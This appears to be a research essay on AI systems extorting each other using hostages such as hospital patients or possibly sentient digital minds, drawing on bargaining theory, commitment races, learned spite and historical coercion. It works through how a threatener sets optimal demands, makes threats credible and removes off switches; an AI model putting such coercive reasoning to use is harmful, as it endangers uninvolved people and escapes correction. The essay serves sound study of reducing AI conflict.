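Suppose a victim disvalues the torment of each digital mind at 1, and the threatener loses 0.01 by tormenting one. With 79 minds, the threat would be about as good for the threatener as the threat to the patients. With 1,000 minds, the victim's loss would exceed the threatener's by 990. Most of this extra leverage is useless if the victim has little to give, but it can compensate for weak credibility. If the victim saw only a one in ten chance of the threat being carried out, its expected loss would still be 100, more than the 80 it would lose if the patients were certain to die. A sensible victim might respond by doubting larger threats more, because a threatener loses nothing by stating a larger number.

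Better security at the hospital would not protect these hostages, and the law might not either. Sachs found that American extortion statutes generally prohibited threats against other people and their property, but not an owner's threat to destroy something of his own. The owner of a Picasso could threaten to burn it unless art lovers paid him. If the law treated digital minds as property, someone who owned the computers they ran on might be just as free to threaten them.

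Nobody knows whether programs can suffer. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that conscious emulations (software reproductions of whole brains) would probably be vulnerable, and that ethicists have given this problem less attention than others. But whether a threat works depends on what the victim believes. If the victim were certain that programs feel nothing, threatening them would achieve as little against it as threatening patients does against the supply system. A victim that thought there was a reasonable chance programs could suffer might give in to protect ones that in fact felt nothing.

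### Governments and altruists as victims

The victim may also be human. A government is an obvious target because it is responsible for millions of people who would take no part in the bargaining. But as Churchill's response to the air raids suggests, a government may not act on everything its citizens suffer. If it cared mainly about keeping its economy running, threatening the power grid might work better than threatening people in nursing homes.

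Almost any being can serve as a hostage against an altruist who cares about all suffering. A threatener has to endanger a parent's own child to put pressure on that parent, but it can put pressure on someone who cares about every animal by endangering any animal, including one it has bred for the purpose.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss an example in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (August 2025). Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals, but Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value at all. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

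Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. If some threateners carried out their threats, a small share of the world's resources might be enough to do enormous damage. On many moral views bad things count for more than good ones, and some bad things may also take far fewer resources to produce. For example, if a given amount of computing power could produce fifty times as much bad as good, using 2 per cent of the available computing power to carry out threats would outweigh the good produced with the other 98 per cent.

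But caring about all suffering isn't enough to make someone worth threatening. People who care about animals have no shared fund and nobody who can decide for all of them, so each can leave the others to pay. This may be one reason threats like the one against Toby are rare. An AI system that cared about all suffering and controlled a large charity's money would be a much better target, because it could decide alone to hand that money over.

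### Reasons to doubt that threateners would use people

A threatener may not need hostages. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) raises the possibility that advanced AI will make coercion easier and broader in scope, and its examples include cyberattacks on rival agents and denying them resources. Almost every system needs computing power, whatever its goals, so a threatener can use the prospect of cutting off that power without knowing much about the victim's values, but to use a hostage well it has to know whom the victim cares about and how much.

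For this reason, threats against resources will probably be more common than threats against people, especially when the demand is small. Threats against resources are less useful for large demands, because no system would give up most of its processors to save a few of them. They may also endanger people indirectly. If the hospital system needs its processors to keep the ventilators running, cutting off the processors would kill patients.

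Many AI systems may also not care about people in the way a threat requires. A system trained never to harm anyone would refuse to switch off the ventilators itself, but it might also refuse to give up anything to stop another system from doing so. A threatener that knew this, and had no human to make demands of instead, would gain nothing by threatening patients. It is hard to predict how common such systems will be. A rule against causing harm may be enough for a system that writes software, but a hospital wants one that will go to some trouble to keep patients alive.

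A powerful victim, or a government acting for it, might also put hostages out of the threatener's reach. In *Of Rabbits and Hunger Strikes*, Sachs quotes a reply to his earlier piece from the legal scholar Lior Strahilevitz, who thought that animal cruelty laws should deal with threats like the one against Toby. Strahilevitz proposed that the state take an owner's property by compulsory purchase if refusing his demands might drive him to destroy it to keep his threats credible. In the hospital case, a government could take over the ventilators and disconnect them from the network. Protecting digital minds this way would be much harder, because the threatener might have copies on computers that nobody else knew about.

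Laws against threats would help if every powerful party obeyed them. But Moorhouse and MacAskill say it isn't obvious that groups with different values would agree on a legal system that reliably prevented the worst threats, or that such a system would be stable.

### How plausible researchers find this route

When the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, covered Clifton's research agenda on conflict between AI systems, its editor saw few plausible paths to s-risks. The editor saw little reason for an amoral AI system to prefer that humans suffer rather than not exist, and little reason to expect an immoral one. The editor therefore considered conflict, with the possibility of threats being carried out, the most plausible route.

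This comparison of threats with other possible causes of vast suffering doesn't imply that such threats are likely. The editor thought an amoral system was more likely to harm people through indifference, and favoured research on that problem unless one believed that s-risks far outweighed every other risk.

A reader objected that vast suffering could arise without threats. If a civilisation spread across galaxies used even 0.01 per cent of its resources on programs that contained suffering, such as simulations of nature or extremely realistic video games, the total could exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. The editor accepted the point and narrowed the claim to the biggest s-risks, those involving widespread optimisation for suffering.

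The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Clifton's agenda, went further, suggesting that threats by powerful AI agents or AI-assisted people against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. But expected suffering is the amount of suffering multiplied by its probability, so even a very unlikely event can be among the largest sources if it would cause enough suffering.

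MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a shorter account of their 2025 essay, that threats might be quite hard to prevent. They thought that if nobody prevented them, the future could easily lose much of its value or even "end up worse than nothing." They didn't estimate how likely this was, and in the longer essay they acknowledged they hadn't looked into threats in much depth.

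They also observed that very little has been published on threats. Learning about the topic can sometimes make threats more likely, so researchers are reluctant to share their work widely. This is understandable, but outsiders can't easily check how well the specialists' judgements stand up to criticism, or whether their private views differ from their published ones.

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* draws on a 2019 survey that asked researchers to estimate the probabilities of five AI risk scenarios, including war and deliberate misuse. The survey doesn't show how likely researchers thought extortion using hostages was, because it wasn't one of the five. A respondent worried about AI systems extorting each other could have counted it as war, misuse or something else. Respondents gave a median probability of 20 per cent to scenarios other than these five, and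 their median confidence in their own estimates was only 2 out of 7.

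## Why threats are carried out and what follows

If the hospital system refuses to hand over the processors and the threatener switches off the ventilators, the threatener loses 2, the hospital system loses 80 and the patients die. Before the refusal, the two systems could have agreed on any concession worth less than 80 to the hospital system, and both would have been better off. Capable systems should be good at finding such deals, so it is puzzling that a threatener would ever carry out its threat.

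Wars pose the same puzzle. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagined two parties dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each, and both do better with any split that gives each more than that. Fearon set aside irrational leaders and leaders who leave the harms of war to their soldiers and citizens, although he thought the latter very important in practice. He found two convincing reasons why rational parties might still fail to reach a deal: private information and an inability to make binding promises. He found a third explanation, that some disputed things cannot be divided, less compelling.

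### Secrets and bluffs

If both parties in Fearon's example are sure they would win, each expects $80 from fighting and no split can satisfy both. Rational parties with the same information shouldn't disagree like this, so at least one of them must know something the other doesn't. Even if they agree about who would win, one may be unsure how much the other minds fighting. Fearon modeled this case with a state that seizes some territory and a neighbour that can accept the loss or go to war. Taking more territory raises the risk of war but leaves the first state better off if the neighbour gives way. Unless war would harm the first state a great deal, its best choice usually involves some risk of war.

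The neighbour cannot show what it would fight for just by announcing it. If the first state took less whenever it heard a warning, every neighbour would issue one, so the warning would carry no information. In July 1914, Russian officials warned Germany that Russia would fight rather than let Austria crush Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg," and the warnings had little effect in Berlin. The hospital system has the same problem in reverse. It wants the threatener to think it cares little about the patients, but every other victim would want the same, however much it cared.

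A signal is more convincing if sending it involves a loss that a bluffer wouldn't accept. States mobilize troops or sign alliances, and Fearon pointed out that a state may have to run a real risk of war to be believed. When there are hostages, the loss may fall on other people instead of the sender. For example, the hospital system could show that it cared little about its patients by ignoring a smaller threat and letting a few of them die.

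Some information is too valuable to share even if the other side would believe it. In 1904 the Japanese chief of staff gave his country an even chance of beating Russia, while Russian leaders were almost certain Russia would win. To prove them wrong, Japan might have had to explain how it planned to attack. Similarly, if the hospital system had a secret way to restart the ventilators, describing it might persuade the threatener to give up, but might also help the threatener block it.

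### A demand that nearly half of victims refuse

A simple model shows how often uncertainty could lead to execution. Suppose the threatener knows only that the hospital system's disvalue for the patients' deaths is somewhere between 0 and H, with every value equally likely (a uniform distribution). It makes a single demand, D, and has bound itself to carry out the threat if the victim refuses, at a cost of c. The victim concedes if its disvalue is greater than D, so the chance of refusal is D/H. The threatener's expected gain is

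D(1 − D/H) − c(D/H).

Raising the demand brings in more from each victim that concedes, but fewer victims concede and the threatener has to carry out more threats. These effects balance when

D = (H − c)/2.

The chance of refusal is then (H − c)/2H, which is just under half whenever c is small compared with H.

| Highest possible disvalue (H) | Cost of execution (c) | Best demand | Victims that refuse | Threatener's expected gain |
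|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 | 39 | 48.75% | 19 |
| 800 | 2 | 399 | 49.9% | 199 |
| 80 | 40 | 20 | 25% | 5 |

If the threatener in the first row demanded 10 instead of 39, only one victim in eight would refuse, but the threatener's expected gain would fall from 19 to 8.5. It accepts a high risk of having to kill the patients because it would lose only 2 by doing so.

Making the threatened harm ten times greater, as in the second row, barely changes the share of threats carried out, because the threatener raises its demand to match. If the hostages' suffering also grows tenfold, the expected suffering is slightly more than ten times as great. Threats are carried out less often when the threatener loses more by doing so. If this loss, c, rises from 2 to 40, perhaps because someone will retaliate, the threatener demands about half as much and about half as many victims refuse.

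These percentages depend on the uniform distribution. If the threatener knew that the victim's disvalue was between 40 and 80, it would demand 40 and nobody would refuse. If nine victims in ten had a disvalue of 80 and the tenth didn't care at all, the threatener would demand almost 80 and carry out one threat in ten. The result also depends on the victim being able to meet the demand. If no victim could hand over more than 39, raising H from 80 to 800 would cut refusals from 48.75 per cent to about 4.9 per cent. The threatener would carry out a tenth as many threats, but each would be ten times worse, so the expected suffering would stay the same.

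In the first row, the victims that refuse are those with a disvalue below 39, averaging 19.5. But the patients suffer and die in the same way however little the system protecting them cares. Measuring the damage by what the bargainers lose would therefore underestimate it most when threateners carry out their threats.

### Promises and prizes that can't be split

Two parties may know everything about each other and still fail to make a deal, because neither can trust the other to keep it. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot. Fearon explains preventive war similarly. A declining state attacks a rising one because it fears the terms it would have to accept later, and the rising state cannot credibly promise not to demand them.

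Some concessions make this problem worse by strengthening the party that receives them. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives the example of high ground between two armies, and expects similar trouble when people and AI systems bargain over whether an AI system may improve itself or must accept an off switch. Processors may be another such concession. If the hospital system hands over a third of its processors, the threatener will be better able to break into something else and make a new demand. Giving up 39 once to avoid a loss of 80 makes sense, but three such concessions would total 117, so a hospital system that expected three such demands would do better to refuse the first.

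In a dispute over something indivisible, there may be no middle position to agree on. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which two princes could not easily share. Fearon noted, however, that states can usually compensate each other with money or with concessions on other issues, and that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are another commitment problem. Two countries could draw lots for a holy site, for example, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result unless something bound it to do so. The hospital system could likewise offer the threatener a one-in-three chance of getting all the processors, but this would work only if both could be held to the outcome.

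### Reputations and mistakes

A threatener that expects to make more threats has another reason to carry out this one if backing down would lose it future opportunities. In the first row of the table, the opportunity to threaten a new victim is worth about 19 to the threatener, which loses only 2 by switching off the ventilators. It is therefore better off killing the patients than losing even one such opportunity.

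The hospital system may refuse for a similar reason, to discourage the next threatener. Fearon suggests that a small nation may fight a losing war against a large one to become known as hard to subjugate. If both sides are protecting their reputations with parties unconnected to the hospital, they may reject a deal that would suit them both in this dispute, and patients may die as a result.

Fearon's explanations assume that everyone reasons perfectly, but real parties make mistakes. They may draw different conclusions from the same evidence because the question is too hard for them. Goldstein expects this to be a particular problem between people and AI systems, which may analyse data in very different ways. He adds that people may assume AI systems will always be docile and so not realize there is anything to bargain about. AI systems can also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations,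 and may act too quickly for people to correct their decisions. In the hospital case, the director might take the message for a hoax, or the hospital system might agree to the demand at one minute to midnight in a format that the threatener's program doesn't recognize.

### What inspecting each other's code could remove

AI systems might be able to prove what they want by letting others inspect their minds, which people can't do. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* considers how far this would help. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities. The essay is part of *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a 2022 sequence by Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni.) Two systems could let each other inspect copies of themselves. If one had a weakness it wanted to hide, the copies could examine each other in isolation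 and report only what the originals needed to reach a deal. The two systems could make a promise binding by building a successor whose goal was to carry out their agreement.

If this worked perfectly, it would remove private information and the inability to commit. It would also weaken the reputational motive, since a threatener whose future victims could read its code wouldn't have to kill anyone to show them what it would do.

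Victims might reveal their preferences voluntarily. A hospital system with a disvalue of 20 would refuse to pay 39, so it would gain by proving its figure and getting a demand for 15 instead. Threateners would then assume that any victim offering no proof cared more than that, which would give the next least concerned victims a reason to offer proof too. Economists call this unraveling. Clifton notes that it doesn't always happen, for example when a party can't reveal how much it cares without also revealing something that makes it vulnerable.

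Complete openness would save the patients in the uniform example, but it would also make extortion more profitable. A threatener that knew each victim's disvalue could demand almost that much and never be refused. With H at 80, its average gain would rise from 19 to nearly 40. The victims that cared most would lose the most, so they would have good reason to keep their code private.

Clifton also gives reasons why even very capable systems might not reach this point. AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine each other or design transparent successors. Once they can, the work may take so long that a system that stops to do it falls behind its rivals. Some systems may be so complex that the only way to learn how they would respond to a threat is to run expensive simulations. It may also be hard to verify what they disclose.

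If AI systems became somewhat better at making their commitments credible, they might make threats more often, and total losses could grow. Clifton says unpublished modeling at the Center on Long-Term Risk supports this, though outsiders can't check the modeling.

Goldstein's paper is about war between AI systems and humanity, where at best only one side could inspect the other. He points out that nobody can read the plans of today's AI systems from their code, because those plans emerge from training instead of being written by a designer. Better tools might make the plans readable, but a human target, such as a hospital director, still couldn't send the threatener a copy of herself to inspect.

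### Commitment races

Inspection also can't prevent conflicts that begin before anyone can inspect anything. In the game of chicken, a driver gains an advantage by being the first to throw away the steering wheel, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, worries that AI systems could get caught in this kind of race. Each would benefit from learning more before committing but would also want to commit before the other, so they might commit while they still knew too little.

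The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in a research agenda from April 2026. Two AI systems want the same resource, and each can build a successor that is locked into demanding 60 per cent of it. Because each system needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before discovering that the total is 120 per cent.

This can happen without either system being foolish. Suppose the resource is worth 100 and two flexible systems would split it equally. A system that locks in its demand gets 60 from a flexible opponent, which is left with 40. If both lock in, they fight and end up with 10 each. If a system thinks its opponent is 80 per cent likely to be flexible, it can expect 50 from locking in and 48 from staying flexible, so it locks in. Locking in has the higher expected payoff whenever that probability is above 75 per cent. If the opponent reasons the same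 way, both lock in and they fight.

A conditional commitment could solve this, but an opponent can exploit it. Each system could demand 60 per cent but back down if it found that the other had made an incompatible demand. An opponent that expected this could demand 60 per cent unconditionally and be sure of getting it, so each system may make an unconditional commitment instead. Clifton suggests adding further rounds, so that if two commitments clash, the systems try to settle the clash by a second bargaining process, and if that fails, by a third. This could help if both systems adopted it, but a system might still hope to gain by refusing to go on to the next round.

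Parties can end up in this position without being greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies heavily, but they use slightly different theories of fair bargaining to decide what counts as bullying. When they meet years later, each sees the other's idea of a reasonable request as bullying, and they become locked in all-out war.

In the hospital case, the threatener might install a program that will switch off the ventilators at midnight unless the hospital system hands over the processors. At the same moment, the hospital system might bind itself never to concede to threats. Either might have acted differently if it had seen the other's commitment first. By the time each learns what the other has done, the threatener can't stop the program and the hospital system can't hand over the processors. Knowing exactly how much the other cared about the patients would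 not change this.

A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), argued that a system need not hurry to commit. It could think for as long as it liked, provided it didn't look at the other side's commitment before making its own. The post also proposed graduated punishments, so that a small clash would do only limited damage. For example, if two parties each claim 51 per cent of a pie, each destroys whatever the other has above 49 per cent, plus another half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent.

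The same rule works less well when the demands are further apart. If each party claimed 60 per cent, both would end up with 20 and more than half the pie would be destroyed. The rule is also harder to apply to ventilators than to pies because a ventilator is either on or off, although a threatener could vary the probability of switching it off. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. A party might benefit from making an exception for opponents that had bound themselves without knowing about the exception, and such exceptions would again reward parties that bound themselves early. The author still hoped that graduated punishments could keep a small overlap between demands from causing a disaster.

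### When the harm stops

Once the ventilators have been off for a few minutes, the patients are dead and there is nothing left to bargain over. But a threatener could keep a power grid down for months or, if programs can suffer, torment digital minds for years. A strategic threatener that is still free to stop will continue only while it expects to gain more than it loses from another day of harm. It will stop if the victim has nothing left that the threatener wants, or proves that it will never give in.

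Execution also gives the threatener information. *The Causes of War*, a lecture outline, treats war as bargaining in which the fighting reveals what the parties had hidden. In the uniform example, a victim that refuses to pay 39 shows that its disvalue is below 39. Suppose the threatener can inflict the same harm again each month, and the victim treats each demand as if it were the last. The threatener's best demand is 18.5 in the second month and about 8 in the third. After five refusals, it would expect to lose by making another threat, so it would stop.

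But a victim that knew the demand would fall might refuse a demand of 39 and wait, even if it disvalued the harm at 60. To prevent this, the threatener could bind itself never to lower its demand. The harm would then continue after both sides had learned everything that might have helped them settle. This fits a view that Wikisum's *War as a Commitment Problem*, an unsigned summary of Powell's article, attributes to him: private information explains the outbreak of wars better than their duration.

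Automatic enforcement could prolong the harm further. A threatener that has a program carry out its threat must decide beforehand how long the program will run, and it will choose the length for its effect on the victim. If ten times as much torment multiplies both the harm to the victim and the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat by ten, H rises to 800 and c to 20. The best demand is then 390, and the share of refusals is still 48.75 per cent, but the threatener's expected gain is ten times as large. The threatener therefore does better by threatening the longer torment, as long as victims have enough to give. It also has a reason to remove any off switch, because a victim that knew the program could be cancelled would doubt the threat. Without an off switch, the program would run for its full term after a refusal, even though neither side still wanted it to.

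People can rarely bind themselves like this. Even someone who swears lifelong revenge may later tire of it. Kokotajlo argues that devastating commitments would be much easier for AI systems, which could alter their own code. One of his examples is the grim trigger, a game theory strategy of punishing a single offence permanently.

A threatener might also continue the harm to protect its reputation. If it had threatened a year of harm and stopped after a week, later victims might expect the same leniency. This reason to continue would disappear if nobody was watching or if it had no more threats to make, whereas a program with no off switch would continue in either case.

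Some of the customs that limit harm in human wars may also be missing. Goldstein observes that each side has a reason to spare the other's civilians because its own civilians are exposed. AI systems may have no civilians, so humans would have nothing comparable to threaten in order to protect their own. To create some symmetry, he borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that governments publish price lists for acts of war. A list for AI systems might match each human city with a cluster of computers. The problem would be less severe between two AI systems that both protected people, since each could threaten the other's people, but more people would then be in danger.

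A malicious agent would keep doing harm after it stopped being useful, even if no one was watching. A strategic threatener would stop in exchange for a small concession, and might even agree to settle the dispute by a simulated conflict instead of a real one. However, this difference helps the hostages only while the threatener can still stop. Once it has started a program that it can't stop, the program may do just what a malicious agent would have done.

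### Spite as a substitute for commitment

So far the threatener has needed a binding program or a reputation to make its threat credible, because after a refusal it would rather do nothing than carry out the threat. An agent that wants the victim to suffer a loss doesn't have this problem. Clifton calls this preference spite. A purely spiteful agent behaves as though its goal were to make another agent's outcomes as bad as possible. Clifton considers pure spite quite unlikely, but milder spite also matters because it offsets part of what the spiteful party loses in a conflict.

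If the threatener in the hospital case valued each unit of the victim's loss as much as 0.01 units of its own gain, it would gain 0.8 from the victim's loss and so lose only 1.2 by carrying out the threat, instead of 2. A much smaller concern for its reputation would then make the threat believable. At 0.025 units, it would break even. At 0.03, it would gain 0.4 overall by killing the patients after a refusal, so the victim could believe the threat even if the threatener had not committed to carrying it out.

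But spite also makes it harder to believe that the threatener will spare the patients if it is paid. A threatener that gains 0.4 by killing the patients after a refusal would gain the same 0.4 by killing them after payment. The hospital system would therefore have little reason to pay unless something held the threatener back, such as a binding commitment to spare the patients or the prospect of future payments.

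An agent that wanted to harm the victim only after a refusal would avoid this difficulty. Clifton describes a related preference called unforgivingness, where an agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept anything but the settlement it prefers. Its threats are credible because it would rather punish than compromise, and its promises can be credible because it has no wish to punish an opponent that agrees to its terms. If two unforgiving agents want different settlements, they behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to make one. They may also never have a reason to stop punishing each other. Clifton again regards the extreme form as unlikely, but notes that in one simple evolutionary model of bargaining, a minority of unforgiving agents can survive alongside more flexible ones.

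An AI system could acquire spite without anyone intending it. Evolutionary theorists have studied how natural selection can favor animals that harm others even when doing so also harms themselves, and Clifton suggests that training could create similar pressures. Suppose developers train agents in pairs and keep whichever has the higher score. An agent that gives up 1 point to make its rival lose 5 improves its relative position by 4, so the training rewards it for doing harm that brings it no direct benefit. A system could also learn spite by misreading human behavior. People in negotiations often wrongly assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and a system that didn't recognize this mistake might conclude that the negotiators wanted their opponents to lose.

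Clifton proposes finding and removing training environments that reward these preferences, as long as this doesn't make the agents less competitive. Developers could also test for conflict-prone behavior and look for signs of it inside the system. In the hospital case, they would have to detect weak preferences, since even a threatener that cared forty times as much about its own gains as about the victim's losses would be willing to carry out its threat.

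## What the record of human coercion shows

Governments and criminals have long made threats that endanger people they have nothing against, and the results help test bargaining theory. If the theory is right, threateners should find out what their victims value and aim at it, and worse threats should win more concessions. History supports the first prediction much better than the second.

### What nuclear planners chose to threaten

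American nuclear planners had to decide in advance what they would destroy if the Soviet Union attacked, and some officials wrote down their reasons. They were trying to deter an attack rather than extract a concession, but like the threatener in the hospital case, they had to work out which loss the Soviets most wanted to avoid.

In the summer of 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed PD-59, a top-secret order on the use of nuclear weapons. Its text, now public as the State Department's *Presidential Directive/NSC–59*, called for plans that could aim most of a first response at military forces and control centres. It also called for options for attacks on the Soviet political system and general industry that the president could withhold for a long time.

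The argument about what Soviet leaders valued came from Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown. That August, the news agency NZPA reported in *U.S. tries to calm N-strategy worries* that Brown had told NATO governments that even a limited American response could impose an unacceptable loss on the Soviet leaders in terms of what they valued most. He named political and military control, military power and the industry that sustained it.

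Brown explained in the Department of Defense's annual report for fiscal year 1982 that Soviet leaders would judge the risks of war "using their models, not ours," so American planners had to start from those models even if they thought them wrong. He believed the leaders cared at least as much about the survival of their regime as about any losses to the population short of those in a general nuclear war. A threat to kill Soviet citizens might therefore move them less than a threat to the Soviet state. Schelling had made the same point about Churchill and the air raids on London.

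Brown also wanted to spare some of what the Soviet leaders valued. If a war began, the United States would need to leave enough valuable resources intact but still under threat to give the enemy a strong reason to stop. He could imagine many situations in which destroying the Soviet leadership would be a mistake, because somebody had to be able to end the war.

Aiming at other targets would not have saved the Soviet population. Brown wrote that the United States did not target civilians as such, but Soviet industry and workers were in the same cities. For massive exchanges against military and economic targets, his lowest estimate of Soviet deaths was 23 to 34 million and his highest was 64 to 100 million.

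This is good evidence that officials thought about threats the way the theory predicts, but weaker evidence that such thinking determined the targets. Brown insisted that the policy refined earlier doctrine, and that American plans had never relied only on massive attacks against cities. There was also a purely military reason to aim at military targets. William Odom, a White House aide who worked on the directive, predicted in a memorandum quoted by the National Security Archive that leaders would not want to "waste" scarce weapons on anything else. Destroying an army hurts a government that values it and also leaves that government without one, so we can't tell from the list of targets which effect the planners cared about more.

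The idea of threatening what an opponent values outlasted the Soviet Union. According to Nukestrat's *SAG Study*, advisers to the US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, concluded in 1995 that it was critical to understand in advance what an adversary values. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) tells planners to "first and foremost, hold at risk what adversaries value most." But it also rejects reliance on a counter-value approach, which usually means threatening cities and industry, and requires every plan to comply with the law of armed conflict. A government can thus adopt the idea and still rule out some of the targets it might suggest.

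### Stolen therapy records

Early ransomware gangs locked a victim's files and offered to sell the key. Organisations learned to keep backups, so many gangs now also copy the files and threaten to publish them, a harm that backups can't undo.

An extortionist obtained the records of about 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a company that ran psychotherapy clinics in Finland. The files included therapists' notes on what patients had said in confidence. In the autumn of 2020 he demanded 40 bitcoins, then worth about €450,000, to keep the records secret. The company didn't pay, and he began publishing them, roughly a hundred patients at a time.

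He then wrote to the patients themselves and demanded €200 from each, rising to €500 for anyone who missed the first deadline. Until then, he had used them as hostages in bargaining with the company. Threatening them directly fits the theory, because the person whose secret it was minded its exposure most. If every patient had paid €200, he would have collected about €6.6 million, almost fifteen times what he had asked of the company.

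Hardly any patients are known to have paid. A Finnish district court convicted a man of the crimes in April 2024, and he appealed. The court counted more than 20,000 attempts to extort patients, of which only about 20 succeeded. That is a known success rate of around one in a thousand, though some patients may have paid without telling anybody.

The patients had a great deal to lose, so the theory has to explain why they refused to pay. Part of the reason is that the whole database had already appeared online before the extortionist wrote to them, apparently because he had uploaded it by mistake. Patients who knew this had little to gain by paying. Even without the mistake, they would have had to trust a criminal to delete files that he could copy in seconds. A promise not to release stolen data is hard to believe, however much the victim values the secret.

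### How often threats between states work

In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, the political scientist Todd Sechser (2011) collected 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change the existing situation and threatened military force if it refused. The demand had to be for something material, such as territory, a new policy, money or the removal of a leader. Sechser left out threats made during wars, threats against rebels or terrorists, and cases where a state had already taken what it wanted and was only warning the other side not to take it back.

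He counted a threat as successful if the target voluntarily met the main substance of the demand. By this measure 87 of the 210 threats succeeded.

| Threats | Number | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41.4% |
| Challenger spent more than the target on its military | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger did not spend more | 47 | 59.6% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 33 | 18.2% |
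| Challenger had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger mobilized or displayed its forces | 162 | 50.0% |
| No such display | 48 | 12.5% |

States with larger budgets and nuclear weapons did worse, which suggests that greater power to hurt is not enough. However, these figures describe what the challengers owned, which may differ from what they threatened to use. Of the six successes by nuclear states against non-nuclear ones, Sechser thought that only the Soviet threat against France during the 1956 Suez crisis could plausibly have invoked nuclear weapons. The other five, such as the American threat that removed the Trujillo regime from the Dominican Republic in 1961, involved ordinary force. Very few of the 210 cases can therefore show how a victim responds to a nuclear threat.

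*Standoffs*, a chapter from a book on nuclear weapons and coercion, analyses more than 200 such threats and also finds that nuclear states succeed no more often than others. It argues that this is because a challenger's survival is rarely at stake when it makes a demand, so the consequences of using nuclear weapons would be too severe for the challenger to make the threat credible. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) is less dismissive. It puts the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 per cent and argues that a large advantage in the ability to inflict nuclear damage should help, unless the states had already taken it into account when they decided to enter the crisis.

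Sechser offers another reason why strong states do badly. A strong challenger is more able than a weak one to make further demands, so its target has a greater interest in showing that it won't give in.

The contrast between threats with and without a display of force suggests that credibility matters a lot, since moving troops is some evidence that a state means to use them. But states may mobilize mainly when they care most about the outcome, and Sechser warns that simple comparisons like these can't replace analyzing several factors together. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a thesis that catalogues American threats since 1970 from more than 124,000 archival documents, casts doubt on the standard theories of how such signals work.

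### Why bombing civilians has seldom worked

Air raids on cities come closer to the hospital case, because the attacker uses civilians as hostages against their government. For his 1996 book *Bombing to Win*, the political scientist Robert Pape studied 40 cases from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War. For each one, he asked whether military pressure had made the target accept the attacker's political demands, and how much air power had contributed.

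Pape distinguished punishment, which hurts civilians so that their government will stop fighting, from denial, which convinces the government that it will fail militarily. He found that coercion worked through denial, and rarely if ever through punishment or attacks on leaders. In *Bombing to Win*, an essay named after Pape's book, Major Simon Mace quotes his stronger conclusion that no strategic bombing campaign has ever been decisive. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, other scholars complained that Pape's categories were too mechanistic. For example, a raid on an arms factory in a crowded city may be both punishment and denial.

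Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, tested the idea statistically on every attempt at coercion by air power they could identify between 1917 and 1999. Of these 53 attempts, 19 succeeded, according to the passage quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). Horowitz and Reiter estimated the effects of several factors together and found that attackers did better when the target's military was more vulnerable, but that how vulnerable its civilians were made no difference. With only 19 successes, a study could easily miss a modest effect. Still, two studies with different methods reached similar results, and they are the best historical evidence against the claim that the worst threats are the most effective.

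The obvious explanation is that the leaders didn't care enough about their people. Brown thought this was partly true of the Soviet leaders. If it is generally true, the bombing record fits the theory well, because the attackers targeted people whom the leaders could bear to lose. But elected leaders, who need their citizens' votes, should then have given in more readily than dictators, and Horowitz and Reiter found that the type of government had no effect. Attacks on the leaders themselves should also have worked well, and Pape found that they didn't. Neither finding is conclusive, because an elected leader can lose office by surrendering and an attack aimed at a leader may miss.

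Disbelief explains less here than with nuclear threats. A government whose cities are being bombed has no reason to doubt the enemy's willingness to bomb, but it may doubt that the enemy can do much worse, or that the bombing will stop if it surrenders.

Bombing might also make people angry enough to resist when they would otherwise have given in. Writers on compellence have suggested that threats humiliate their targets, and that people fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new. This is plausible, but the two bombing studies compare vulnerability with outcomes and don't measure anger, so a government that refused out of anger would look the same in their data as one that refused because it didn't care.

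The size of the demand may explain more than any of these. Horowitz and Reiter found that coercion was less likely to succeed when the attacker demanded a change of leadership. A ruler asked to give up power, and perhaps his life, may let his subjects suffer almost any harm instead, because he considers conceding worse.

This also helps explain why denial works. Suppose a government values a province at 60 and expects to lose 40 from further air raids. If it is sure it can hold the province, it will fight on, because surrendering the province would be the greater loss. Now suppose its army weakens until it has only an even chance of holding the province, while the expected harm from the raids stays the same. Fighting on then means an expected loss of 30 from the province and 40 from the raids, or 70 in total, so the government will surrender the province and lose 60.

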